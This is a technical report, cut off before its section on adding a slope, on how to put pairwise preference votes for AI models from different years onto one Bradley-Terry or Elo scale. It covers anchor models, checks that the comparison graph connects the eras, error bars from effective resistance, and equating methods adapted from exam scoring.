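# Linking preference data across generations of AI models

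## What it means to put old and new comparisons on one scale

Suppose people in 2023 compared the answers of a language model, A, with those of other models of the time, and in 2026 a different group did the same for a newer model, B. Nobody compared A with B directly, but someone now wants to know how much better B is than A.

Comparing scores from two datasets requires linking them, which means converting the scores from one into the scale of the other. Exam boards face a similar problem when they compare marks on this year's paper with marks on last year's, and statisticians have worked on scores from paired comparisons since the 1920s. In this report, an *era* is a period of data collection with its own models, prompts and judges. A *judge* is the person or AI model that picks the better of two responses.

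### How the data arise and why old models disappear

The best-known collection of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer it side by side with their names hidden, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The names appear only after the vote. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models. Other datasets replace the visitor with an AI judge, but each record still consists of a prompt, two responses and a verdict.

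Researchers often cannot compare A with B by running both today and collecting votes, because A is no longer available as a service. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires models to make room for new ones, so researchers lose access to them for comparative studies. Anthropic retired its Claude 1 models in November 2024 and its Claude 2 models in July 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI currently plans to shut down GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, on 11 December 2026.

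Even a model that still runs may stop receiving votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives reasons for retiring a model, including a newer version in the same series or several rivals that are both cheaper and strictly better. Retiring outclassed models leaves more votes for new ones, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traced some of the unreliability in Arena's rankings to this practice.

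### The Bradley-Terry model

Leaderboards of this kind usually turn votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each item *i* has a single score *s*ᵢ, and the chance that *i* beats *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

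P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

An equivalent form is easier to calculate with. The odds of a win are P / (1 − P), and the natural logarithm of those odds is exactly *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. (Finite scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other.)

Score differences in this formula are in *logits*. Leaderboards more often use Elo points, a unit from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One logit is about 173.7 Elo points.

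| Lead in Elo points | Lead in logits | Odds of winning | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 4.61 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The first 100 points of a lead add 14 percentage points to the win rate, while the last 400 points in the table add only 8. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 rated GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and GPT-4-0613 at 1153. That 64-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 59%, counting a tie as half a win.

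### Each era has its own zero and its own unit

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves each difference unchanged, since (*s*ᵢ + 1000) − (*s*ⱼ + 1000) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ, so every predicted win rate stays the same too. The analyst therefore has to choose where zero lies, because no number of votes can determine it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the two common choices, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to set one chosen item to zero.

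Suppose analysts in 2023 and 2026 each make their models' scores sum to zero. A score of 0 then means average for that year's models, and the two zeros may stand for very different levels of quality. Subtracting a 2023 model's score from a 2026 model's would therefore not measure the difference in quality between them. Chess ratings have the same problem. In April 2018, Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2366 from the world federation and 2473 from the US federation, because each federation rates players within its own pool of games.

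A less obvious problem is that the unit can change. A gap in Elo points measures how lopsided the votes are, which depends on the judges as well as the models. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, gave each AI judge a multiplier, γ, so that the log-odds of model *i* beating model *j* are γ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ), where *s* is a model's score. They proved that the votes determine the scores only up to a shift and a rescaling. For example, doubling every score and halving every γ leaves all the predictions unchanged. In one pool of eight judges, their estimates of γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. A score gap of 1 would give the better model a 97% win rate with the highest-γ judge and 51% with the lowest.

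An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit has no γ, so when judges are less able to tell models apart, the scores bunch together. Noise in human votes can also compress the scores, especially for pairs that are far apart. If one vote in ten in some era is a coin toss, a true lead of 100 Elo points shows up as about 90, a lead of 400 as about 327, and a lead of 800 as only about 481. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) explain that mistakes on close pairs resemble the noise the Bradley-Terry model already expects and tend to average out, while mistakes on distant pairs compress the scale. In their simulations, every judge agreed with human votes exactly 60% of the time, and the recovered ranking got worse as more of the disagreement fell on distant pairs.

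So a link between eras needs at least two numbers, a *shift* to line up the zeros and a *slope* to line up the units:

score on the new scale = slope × score on the old scale + shift

Equating methods, which come from educational testing, estimate these two numbers. The coin-toss example suggests that two will sometimes be too few, since no single slope can turn 90 back into 100 and also 481 back into 800.

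### An indirect comparison, step by step

The simplest link uses an *anchor*, a model or stored response that appears in both eras. Let a model C be the anchor. In 2023, A beat C in 60% of their votes. In 2026, C beat B in 15% of theirs. Under the Bradley-Terry model log-odds add up along a chain:

- A against C: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405
- C against B: ln(0.15 / 0.85) = −1.735
- A against B: 0.405 − 1.735 = −1.329, allowing for rounding

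Log-odds of −1.329 for A mean that B should beat A in about 79% of votes, a lead of roughly 231 Elo points.

Hamilton and colleagues take an appealing argument for adding the log-odds from a 1983 paper by Thomas Jech. Suppose we draw one vote between A and C and one between C and B. If A beats C and C beats B, we count a win for A over B. If A loses to C and C loses to B, we count a win for B. We count the other two cases for neither. A win for A then has probability 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09 and a win for B has probability 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34, so A's share of the wins is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.34), which is again 21%. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold.

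They have reason to. The sum is trivial, but it rests on several assumptions about the world.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that quality has a single dimension. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of scores can reproduce the results. Even without such cycles, the model simplifies heavily, using 49 free parameters to describe the 1,225 pairwise win rates among 50 AI models.

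Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the chain rule on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. For each pair of models with at least three shared opponents, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by votes against the shared opponents. If the chain rule held perfectly, the slope of direct against implied log-odds would be 1. The slope was 0.99 among unrelated models but 1.28 among versions of the same model, so direct votes between versions were more lopsided than the chain rule predicted. Different sizes of model within one generation showed the same pattern. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes (a lead of 105 Elo points), while their records against other models implied 60.3% (73 points). This is probably because near-copies share most of their traits, so people judge them on the few details that differ.

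This is encouraging for A and B if they come from different developers. If B is a distant successor of A from the same lab, the chain probably understates the gap somewhat (the slope for models from the same lab but different generations was 1.10). But all of these votes came from one website between April 2023 and August 2024. They support adding log-odds among models that were live at around the same time. Comparing models three years apart also depends on the next assumption.

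Linking old and new comparisons through C assumes that C is the same model in 2026 as in 2023, and that the prompts and the judges' standards are similar enough for "beats C" to mean the same thing in both years. LMSYS ran into this problem in 2023, when its ratings put gpt-4-0314 at 1201 and its replacement, gpt-4-0613, at 1152, although many people expected the update to be no worse. The older version had left the site in late June. Users may really have preferred it, but visitors after July may also have asked different things or voted differently, or the older version may have gained from never being compared with the newer models. LMSYS could not tell which from the existing votes, so it put gpt-4-0314 back online and collected 1,000 new votes, in which the model still did well. LMSYS could do this because only a few months had passed and the model could still be run.

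The shape of the curve matters too. The normal distribution, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone used in the 1920s, can replace the logistic curve, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fits are usually very similar. This is true in the range where most of the votes are. If both curves give the stronger model a 76% chance of winning at a lead of 200 points, then at 400 points the normal curve gives 92% and the logistic 91%, a difference that could be detected in few datasets. But at 800 points the weaker model wins about one vote in 430 under the normal curve and one in 101 under the logistic. Leads can easily add up to that size across a link that spans several years.

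### Ranking, distance and predicted win rate

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the link is for.

A *ranking* of A and B requires only the sign of the difference between them. If B's estimated lead is 231 points, the shift could be wrong by 100 points and B would still rank higher. A *distance*, such as "B is 231 points ahead", requires both the right shift and the right slope, because 231 points from an era of careless voters is a bigger difference than 231 points from an era of careful ones. A *predicted win rate* for a match that never took place requires the right shift, slope and curve. It also requires that the pair obey the chain rule and that the voters and prompts be specified.

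The Arena votes show that scores can rank models well and still mispredict how two of them compare head to head. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for relatedness, the average model moved by only 2.2 Elo points and none moved by more than 3 ranks. Yet the uncorrected scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, and it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. More votes against other opponents would not have helped. In simulations of such related pairs, those votes left an error of 2.5 points however many there were, whereas about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate a win rate to within 3 points. Where both models can still run, collecting a few hundred direct votes is more useful than a sophisticated linking method.

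When one model has a very large lead, the predicted win rate can be nearly right even if the estimated lead is badly wrong. Mistaking a 700-point lead for an 800-point one changes the predicted win rate only from 98% to 99%.

### Scoring models and scoring responses

The items in a Bradley-Terry fit can be models, as on a leaderboard, or individual responses. A model's score is an average over whatever prompts people sent. Even if B wins 79% of votes against A, A may be the better model on some kinds of prompt.

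Developers who train on preference data mostly want to score individual responses rather than models. They fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and they use these numbers in the same logistic formula in place of the models' scores. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would not change any prediction. Each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary zero, and one cannot tell from these comparisons alone whether a 2023 poem with a reward of 3 is better than a 2026 bug fix with a reward of 2.

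Responses outlast the models that produced them. A judge in 2026 can read an answer from 2023 beside a new answer to the same prompt, even if the company has since switched the older model off. Each verdict ranks only two pieces of text, so a claim about models A and B would require many such verdicts, on prompts that resemble the intended use.

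## Checking that the comparisons connect the eras, and how precisely

A and B could be compared indirectly because C had votes in both years and won some and lost some each year. Real datasets can fail to meet either condition, and the usual software will often return scores anyway. Before fitting a model, an analyst should check that the votes connect the eras and that there are wins in both directions across the connection. It is worth asking how large an error the connection leaves only if both checks pass.

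### Is the comparison graph connected?

The *comparison graph* is a network with a node for each item and an edge between any two items that judges compared. It is connected if a path of edges leads from every item to every other.

If the 2023 and 2026 votes share no model, the pooled comparison graph splits into two pieces, each with its own arbitrary zero. The votes then fit equally well whether the newer models are far better or far worse than the old ones. Fang and colleagues therefore include a connected graph in their condition for win probabilities to determine the scores once the analyst has fixed a zero.

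Each node should be an exact model version. If a name referred to one version in 2023 and another in 2026, treating it as a single node would falsely connect the two pieces of the graph.

### Wins must run in both directions

A connected graph is not enough. Suppose judges compared three models in 2023 (Old-1, Old-2 and Anchor) and three in 2026 (Anchor, New-1 and New-2). Each cell below gives the number of times the row's model beat the column's model, and a dash means that judges never compared the two.

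| | Old-1 | Anchor | Old-2 | New-1 | New-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-1 | | 60 | 69 | – | – |
| Anchor | 40 | | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Old-2 | 31 | 40 | | – | – |
| New-1 | – | 30 | – | | 50 |
| New-2 | – | 30 | – | 50 | |

Anchor connects the graph, and every model has both won and lost. But the new models won all 60 of their votes against Anchor, so the fit has no finite estimate of how much stronger they are than Anchor.

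Starting from any set of scores, raising both new models by the same amount doesn't change the predictions for New-1 against New-2 or those among the three older models. It does raise the predicted chance of each of the 60 wins over Anchor, so the likelihood keeps rising as the lead grows, and no finite lead fits best. If both new models lead Anchor by 400 Elo points, they have a 0.3% chance of winning all 60 votes. The chance is 55% at 800 points, 94% at 1,200, and 99% at 1,600.

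Once the zero of the scale is fixed, the Bradley-Terry model has exactly one set of best-fitting scores, all of them finite, if and only if the outcomes are *strongly connected*, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Lester Ford found this condition in 1957. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) states it in an equivalent form: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first.

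If the analyst counts a tie as half a win for each side, a single tie between Anchor and New-1 supplies the missing win. Dropping ties from the data can therefore break a sound link.

A simple search tests the condition:

1. Pick any model and list the models it beat.
2. Add the models that those models beat, and continue until the list stops growing.
3. Do the same for losses, listing the models that beat the starting model, then the models that beat those.
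4. If both lists contain every model, the outcomes are strongly connected.

Following the list of wins from Anchor reaches only Old-1 and Old-2, while following the list of losses reaches all four other models. The fault is therefore that Anchor, Old-1 and Old-2 have no recorded wins against the other two models.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, run a similar search for every pair of items and sort the pairs into three kinds. If chains of wins run both ways, as between Old-1 and Old-2, the estimated gap is finite. If they run only one way, as from New-1 to Old-1, the fitted win probability is 1 and the gap is infinite. If there is no chain either way, the fitted probability is arbitrary, as it would be for Old-1 and New-1 if Anchor had never been compared with the new models. The number of steps grows with the cube of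 the number of items, so 200 models need about 8 million steps, which a computer finishes almost at once.

The R package PlackettLuce has a function that reports whether the wins and losses are strongly connected and, if they are not, which items belong together. In an example in the package's manual, one of four items lost its only match, and the manual suggests leaving that item out and fitting the other three. This is reasonable for one stray item, but in the table above it would mean leaving out a whole era.

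The one-sided votes still let an analyst report a lower limit on the new models' lead over Anchor, but not an upper limit. If both models have the same lead, it must be at least 516 points for 60 straight wins to have at least a 5% chance.

One win for Anchor would satisfy Ford's condition, but the link would still be imprecise. A single vote can change the new models' estimated lead by more than 120 points, from about 710 with 1 Anchor win in 60 to about 585 with 2.

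### How software can hide a broken link

Fitting algorithms improve the scores in small steps. On data that fail Ford's condition, the scores keep moving apart without converging. Butler and Whelan note that when such an algorithm reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some of the estimates do not exist. The warning that the limit was reached is therefore useful, but a common remedy removes it.

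The remedy is a penalty on large scores. According to *Notes on Regularization* in the manual for the Python package choix, users whose fit does not converge on sparse data can add a small penalty, starting with a strength α of about 0.0001. In several of the package's routines, this subtracts (α/2) × Σ*s*ᵢ² from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to a normal prior on each score with mean zero and variance 1/α. A unique, finite solution then exists whatever the outcomes were.

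That solution is misleading on a disconnected graph. Adding the same amount to every 2026 score does not change the likelihood, so only the penalty determines their overall level. That penalty, the sum of squared scores, is smallest when the 2026 scores average zero. The same is true of the 2023 scores, so both eras have an average of exactly zero.

Suppose three old models have true scores of 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and three new ones have 1,400, 1,500 and 1,600. With plenty of votes within each era, none between eras, and a weak penalty, the software returns roughly −100, 0 and 100 for the old models and the same three numbers for the new ones. The weakest new model appears 200 points below the best old one, although its true score is 300 points higher. Weakening the penalty further does not help, because any positive penalty strength α gives both eras an average of zero.

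PlackettLuce also guards against infinite scores, by default giving every item some extra wins and an equal number of losses against an imaginary item of fixed strength. This makes any dataset strongly connected. It also places each disconnected group so that its members would win half their matches against the imaginary item on average, which again makes the two generations look about equal. According to the manual, this amounts to a prior belief that all items have equal worth.

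When one side wins every comparison linking the eras, the penalty determines the size of the gap between them. For the five models in the table, the same votes put the new models about 1,870 points ahead of Anchor with α = 0.0001, 1,150 ahead with α = 0.01, and 490 ahead with α = 1.

Error bars do not always reveal that two eras are disconnected. With three models in each era and α = 0.0001, the standard deviation of the gap between the two eras' averages is about 14,000 Elo points, which is too large to miss. With α = 1 it is 142 points, which looks like an ordinary error bar even though no vote provides any information about the gap. It is safer to run the connectivity check on the raw votes, before adding any penalty or imaginary matches. PlackettLuce's *connectivity* function can do this from a table of wins.

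### The error of a chain, and of parallel links

Once the outcomes pass both checks, the analyst can work out how precise the link is. Suppose judges cast *n* independent votes between two models, and one of them wins each vote with probability *p*. The observed win rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A small change in the win rate changes the log-odds by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much, so the variance of the log-odds is the first quantity multiplied by the square of the second:

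variance of the estimated lead ≈ 1 / (*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)), in squared logits

With 400 votes and a win rate near 50%, the variance is 1/(400 × 0.25) = 0.01. The standard error is its square root, 0.1 logits, or about 17 Elo points.

In an indirect comparison, the variances of links in series add, because the total includes every link's error. If there are independent parallel routes, their precisions (1 divided by the variance) add.

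Suppose an anchor has 400 near-even votes against A and 400 against B. The estimated gap between A and B then has a variance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and its standard error is 25 points. A second anchor with the same number of votes provides another route with a variance of 0.02. Each route has a precision (1/variance) of 50, so together they have a precision of 100. The variance falls to 0.01, which brings the standard error back to 17 points.

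| Route from A to B, with near-even votes | Total votes | Variance | Standard error in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 400 votes | 400 | 0.010 | 17 |
| One anchor, 400 votes on each side | 800 | 0.020 | 25 |
| Two anchors, 400 votes on each side of both | 1,600 | 0.010 | 17 |
| Chain of five links, 400 votes each | 2,000 | 0.050 | 39 |
| Two separate chains of five links, 400 votes each | 4,000 | 0.025 | 27 |
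| One anchor, 50 votes on one side and 5,000 on the other | 5,050 | 0.081 | 49 |

A chain of *k* equal links needs *k*² times as many votes as a direct comparison to be equally precise. To match 400 direct votes, a five-link chain would need 2,000 votes per link, or 10,000 in all. Comparing two models through two anchors, with 1,600 votes in total, is likewise no more precise than comparing them directly with 400.

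Dividing a fixed budget among more anchors does not reduce this error. If the 800 votes of the one-anchor design were split between two anchors, with 200 on each side of each anchor, the standard error would still be 25 points. The second anchor would, however, let the analyst check whether the two routes agree.

The same arithmetic gives an error for the example in the previous section, where A won 60% of its votes against C and C won 15% against B. If each of those rates came from 400 votes, the variances are 0.0104 and 0.0196. The second is larger because lopsided votes carry less information. The standard error is 30 points, so B's estimated lead of 231 points has a 95% interval from about 172 to 290. The interval covers only chance variation in the votes and assumes that the votes are independent. If a few people cast most of them, or the same few prompts recur, the real error is larger.

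### Effective resistance

The two rules are not enough when routes share links. Suppose A has 400 votes against an anchor C and 100 against another anchor D, while B has 100 against C and 400 against D. Each route has a variance of 0.05, and together they give a standard error of 27 points. Adding 400 votes between C and D opens a third route, from A to C to D to B. All of its links are well measured, but it shares two of them with the other routes.

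Electrical circuits follow the same arithmetic. If each link is a resistor whose resistance equals its variance, resistances in series add, and in parallel their reciprocals add (Chen, 2023, *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*). If one unit of current enters the network at A and leaves at B, the voltage difference between them is their *effective resistance*, which equals the variance of their estimated difference when there are enough votes. In the example, it falls from 0.025 to 0.0186, which lowers the standard error to 24 points. If all four original links had had 400 votes each, C and D would have been at the same voltage, so no current would have flowed between them, and the 400 votes between C and D would not have made the comparison of A with B more precise.

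For larger networks a computer solves the circuit with a matrix. Give each pair of items the weight *w*ᵢⱼ = *n*ᵢⱼ × *p*ᵢⱼ × (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ), which is the precision of their direct comparison. Build a matrix *L* with −*w*ᵢⱼ in row *i* and column *j*, and with the sum of each item's weights on the diagonal. This is the weighted *Laplacian* of the graph. The effective resistance is then

*R*ᵢⱼ = (*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ)ᵀ *L*⁺ (*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ)

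where *e*ᵢ is a column of zeros with a 1 in position *i*. *L*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *L*, a form of inverse that copes with the arbitrary zero of the scale. Chen proved that, given enough votes, the error of the fitted difference between any two items matches the smallest that any unbiased method could achieve. This holds up to logarithmic terms and a factor that depends on how unequal the directly compared items are.

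The analyst has to compute this for the pair in question, because the standard errors printed beside individual scores depend on the reference point. In an example in PlackettLuce's manual, a taste test of six brands of chocolate pudding, brand 2 has a standard error of 0.19 when the reference is brand 1 and 0.12 when it is the average brand. The discrepancy can be much greater across eras. An old model may have a narrow interval relative to other old models, and a new model relative to other new models, while the difference between the two is very uncertain.

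### Why votes within an era cannot repair a thin link

Suppose the only shared model is an anchor that received 100 near-even votes in 2026. Unlimited votes among the 2023 models, including the anchor, and among the other 2026 models would reduce all the resistances within each era to zero. The 100 votes that join the eras would still have a precision of 100 × 0.25 = 25, leaving a variance of 0.04 and a standard error of 35 points.

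No real dataset with those 100 votes can do better. Rayleigh's monotonicity law, a standard result about circuits, implies that adding votes can never increase an effective resistance, and so taking votes away can never reduce one. Replacing the imaginary unlimited votes with any finite number therefore leaves the variance at 0.04 or more. In general, the variance of a comparison across eras is at least 1/*W*, where *W* is the total precision of all the links that cross from one era to the other.

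The *spectral gap* describes the same weakness for the whole graph. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, written λ₂. It can also be defined by assigning each item a number, so that the numbers average zero and their squares add up to 1. Each link's weight is multiplied by the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends, and the results are added up. The spectral gap is the smallest total that any such assignment can produce.

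With 50 models in each era, one possible choice is to assign 0.1 to every old model and −0.1 to every new one. Links within an era then contribute nothing, and each link between eras contributes 0.04 times its weight. The spectral gap is therefore at most 0.04 × *W*, where *W* is the total weight of the links between eras. With 100 near-even votes between the eras, the gap is at most 1, even if there are millions of votes within each era.

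### A general bound on the error

The most general guarantee to date combines both quantities. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved that when the number of items *N* is large, the following holds for all pairs at once, with probability at least 1 − 1/*N*²:

|(*ŝ*ᵢ − *ŝ*ⱼ) − (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)| ≤ *C* × [ √(*e*^κ × *R*ᵢⱼ × log *N*) + *e*^κ × (log *N*)² / λ₂ ]

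Here *ŝ* is a fitted score, *s* a true one, κ the distance in logits between the best and worst items, and *C* a constant that does not depend on the data. The error in the estimated difference between two items has two parts. One depends on how well the comparisons connect those two items, and the other on how well they connect the graph across its weakest division.

The theorem requires that the Bradley-Terry model be correct, that the votes be independent, that the range κ stay bounded as the number of items *N* grows, and that the spectral gap grow faster than (log *N*)². For 100 models, (log *N*)² is about 21. The two eras of 50 models joined by 100 votes have a spectral gap of at most 1, which is far too small for the theorem to be informative. Even raising the gap to 21 would take more than 2,000 near-even votes between the eras.

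The theorem also takes the set of compared pairs as given. Fang and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis assumes the choice of pairs to be unrelated to the items' strengths. Arena retires models that cheaper rivals outclass, so its data do not strictly meet that assumption. (*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated how a sparse graph can distort such a ranking.)

The bound helps show what kinds of error exist, but it gives no usable error bar because *C* is unspecified and *e*^κ is already 100 for a range of 800 Elo points. The effective resistance accounts for chance variation in the votes, and the term with the spectral gap covers a bias caused by the curvature of the logistic function.

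Han and colleagues demonstrated this bias with an example that resembles a linking problem. Two items are never compared directly, but each has *L* votes against each of *N* − 2 other items, which act as anchors. The true lead of one item over the other is 241 Elo points. For large samples, the estimate has a standard error of 3/√((*N* − 2)*L*) logits and exaggerates the lead by 3/(4*L*) logits. Adding anchors therefore reduces the standard error but not the bias, which shrinks only with more votes per anchor. With 2,046 anchors, the bias is larger than the standard error until each pair has about 128 votes. Even at 50 votes per pair, the bias is under 3 Elo points, so it hardly matters when the anchors are a handful of models with hundreds of votes each. It could matter when the anchors are thousands of stored responses with a few votes each.

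Another of their theorems is more helpful for practical error bars. For a pair chosen in advance, the interval *ŝ*ᵢ − *ŝ*ⱼ ± 1.96 × √*R*ᵢⱼ contains the true difference about 95% of the time. This result requires λ₂² × *R*ᵢⱼ to grow faster than (log *N*)⁴, so that chance variation outweighs the bias.

Han and colleagues tested such intervals on a network that spans several generations, the matches of 1,076 men's tennis professionals from 1980 to 2024. Only 11% of the possible pairs had met, but the standard errors for pairs of players ranged only from 17 to 111 Elo points, with the central 90% between 26 and 78. For nine selected pairs, four of which had never played each other, the intervals contained the true difference between 93.6% and 96.4% of the time. This is good evidence that effective resistance gives correct error bars across long chains. However, they simulated the match results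 from fixed player strengths, so the test could not check whether the intervals stay correct when a player who links two decades gets better or worse in between.

The intervals are least reliable for the best-measured items. In a simulation with 8,192 items, Han and colleagues raised the chance that each of 20 items would be compared with any other item from about 0.8% to 80%. The average error for pairs among those 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039 logits, but their intervals then missed the true difference far more than 5% of the time, because chance variation had become so small that the bias was no longer negligible by comparison. Anchors and flagship models tend to get far more votes than other models, so their published intervals may be too narrow.

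### When each model meets only its contemporaries

Over many years, a dataset of model comparisons looks like a long line. Each model meets others released at about the same time and never meets those from much earlier or later. Chen studied this case, with *N* items in a row, where each item meets those up to *r* places away and every such pair has *L* votes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error for any two items is at most

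√( (*N*/*r*² + 1) / (*r* × *L*) )

The term *N*/*r*² is the extra difficulty that distance adds to a comparison. Once *r* reaches about √*N*, this term is no larger than 1, and comparing the two ends of the line is nearly as easy as comparing neighbours. With 100 models, each would have to be compared with roughly the ten before it and the ten after it. Items on a two-dimensional grid need a much smaller radius, about √(log *N*), because many more parallel routes connect distant items.

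More overlap makes the comparison between eras more precise, even with the same number of votes. In an example with 100 models in order of release and near-even votes, comparing only adjacent models, with 400 votes per pair, joins the first model to the last through a chain of 99 links. The standard error of the rating difference between those two models is then 173 Elo points. Spreading the same 39,600 votes over all pairs up to three places apart leaves about 135 votes per pair but reduces the standard error to 82 points. With 400 votes for each of those pairs, it would be 47 points.

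Chen's result is useful for linking eras because it depends on the largest gap between items that were compared directly, and doesn't limit the total range. This suits successive generations of models, since neighbours are close in quality even when the first and last are far apart. The theorem of Han and colleagues drops an awkward technical condition that Chen needed, but requires the total range to stay bounded.

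However, Chen's guarantee for the line requires very many votes. For 100 models with *r* = 10, where directly compared models differ by up to 120 Elo points, the requirement is about 2,400 votes per pair, multiplied by an unspecified constant. Chen attributes this to a loose step in the proof and expects that far fewer votes would be enough.

### Where the next votes should go

The circuit also shows which new votes would help most. If one unit of current flows from A to B, as before, and two items differ in voltage by *d*, then a few extra votes between those items, with precision *w*, reduce the variance of the A–B comparison by about *w* × *d*². No two items differ more in voltage than A and B, so direct votes between them are the best choice unless the match is very lopsided.

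If direct votes are impossible, new votes should go to the link with the largest voltage drop, which in a single chain is the link with the largest variance. In the design with 50 votes on one side of the anchor and 5,000 on the other, adding a vote to the smaller side reduces the variance about 10,000 times as much as adding one to the larger side.

In the running example, A has been retired and can't receive new votes, so the variance from its 400 votes against C in 2023 is fixed at 0.0104. The standard error of the route through C therefore can't fall below 18 points, however many votes C receives in 2026. The following table shows how 400 more votes would change the current standard error of 30 points. It assumes that no other 2026 model has been compared with C, and that a second anchor, D, has the same record as C against both A and B.

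| Use of the next 400 votes | New standard error in Elo points |
|---|---|
| B against other 2026 models | 30 |
| B against C | 25 |
| B against D, which also has 400 votes against A from 2023 | 21 |
| B's answers against stored answers from A | 17 |

The second anchor is a better use of the votes than the first because it also makes use of 400 old votes. Stored answers are better still because they allow a direct comparison, but the result then holds only for the prompts whose answers someone kept.

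## Choosing an equating method

Once the votes connect two eras well enough, the analyst has to choose how to convert one scale to the other. Most of the evidence about which methods work best comes from exams.

Suppose one group of candidates sits an exam this year, and another group sits a new version next year and gets higher marks. Either the new questions were easier or the new candidates were better, and the exam board can't tell which from the marks alone. If the two versions share some questions, the board can use those to measure how the groups differ and attribute the rest of the gap to the other questions. Moses (2025) calls this the design with nonequivalent groups and an anchor test in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*.

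### How far the analogy with exams holds

In the Rasch model, one of the simplest models of exam answers, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of one opponent, so in preference data each AI model is both a candidate and a question for every model it meets. Anchors correspond to the questions shared between exam versions, and the other models of an era correspond to the candidates who sat one version. Prompts correspond to the exam conditions, and judges to the markers.

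The analogy with exams is weakest here because model generations differ more than exam versions do. Exam boards write each version to the same specification so that versions differ only slightly in difficulty, while developers release new models because they are better than the old ones. *IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991) warns that no equating procedure works adequately for tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability.

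Exams also have more anchors. According to Moses, the traditional advice is for test forms to share at least 20 questions or 20% of the test, whereas a link between eras may depend on three or four models. An anchor model can also become easier or harder to beat when the prompts or judges change, while a printed question with a fixed answer key stays the same.

Exam scores and preference data also need a slope for different reasons. Exam software often sets the candidates' average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so the scale's unit depends on the group's spread of ability. A Bradley-Terry fit takes its unit from the logistic curve, so two such fits need a slope only if one era's judges were more discerning than the other's. Cook and Eignor likewise prescribe adding a constant, without a slope, for the one-parameter exam model.

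### When a link counts as equating

In testing, "equating" means the strictest kind of link, which makes scores from either version of a test interchangeable. Moses lists six requirements for equating, and the table shows what each means for preference data.

| Requirement | What it would mean for two eras of votes |
|---|---|
| Same construct | Both eras measure the same quality, such as general helpfulness |
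| Same conditions | The instructions, interface, prompts and judges are of the same kind |
| Equal and high reliability | Both eras measure scores precisely, and about equally so |
| Equity | A developer would not mind which era's votes scored its model |
| Same result in every subgroup | Coding prompts and poetry prompts give the same shift and slope |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score |

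Moses describes these as aspirations that real exams are unlikely to meet perfectly. Votes collected three years apart, on different prompts and from different people, will often fail the first two outright. The result is then a looser form of linking, which Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, note often uses the same procedures as equating but supports a weaker interpretation. An analyst can still say that a 2026 model would score about 400 points above a 2023 model on the 2023 scale, but not that 2023 voters, with their own prompts, would have produced the same number.

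### Separate fits joined by a shift

The simplest method fits each era's data separately, then adds a constant to one set of scores. Either era's scale can serve as the reference. The example below converts new scores to the old scale, with all scores in logits.

| | Old era | New era | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 0.20 | −1.10 | 1.30 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.60 | −0.65 | 1.25 |
| Anchor 3 | 1.00 | −0.35 | 1.35 |
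| Average | 0.60 | −0.70 | 1.30 |

The shift is the anchors' average old score minus their average new score:

shift = 0.60 − (−0.70) = 1.30

A new model that scored 0.80 in its own era gets 2.10 on the old scale, and one that scored 3.00 gets 4.30. If some anchors have far more votes than others, a weighted average of the differences is more precise.

### Adding a slope

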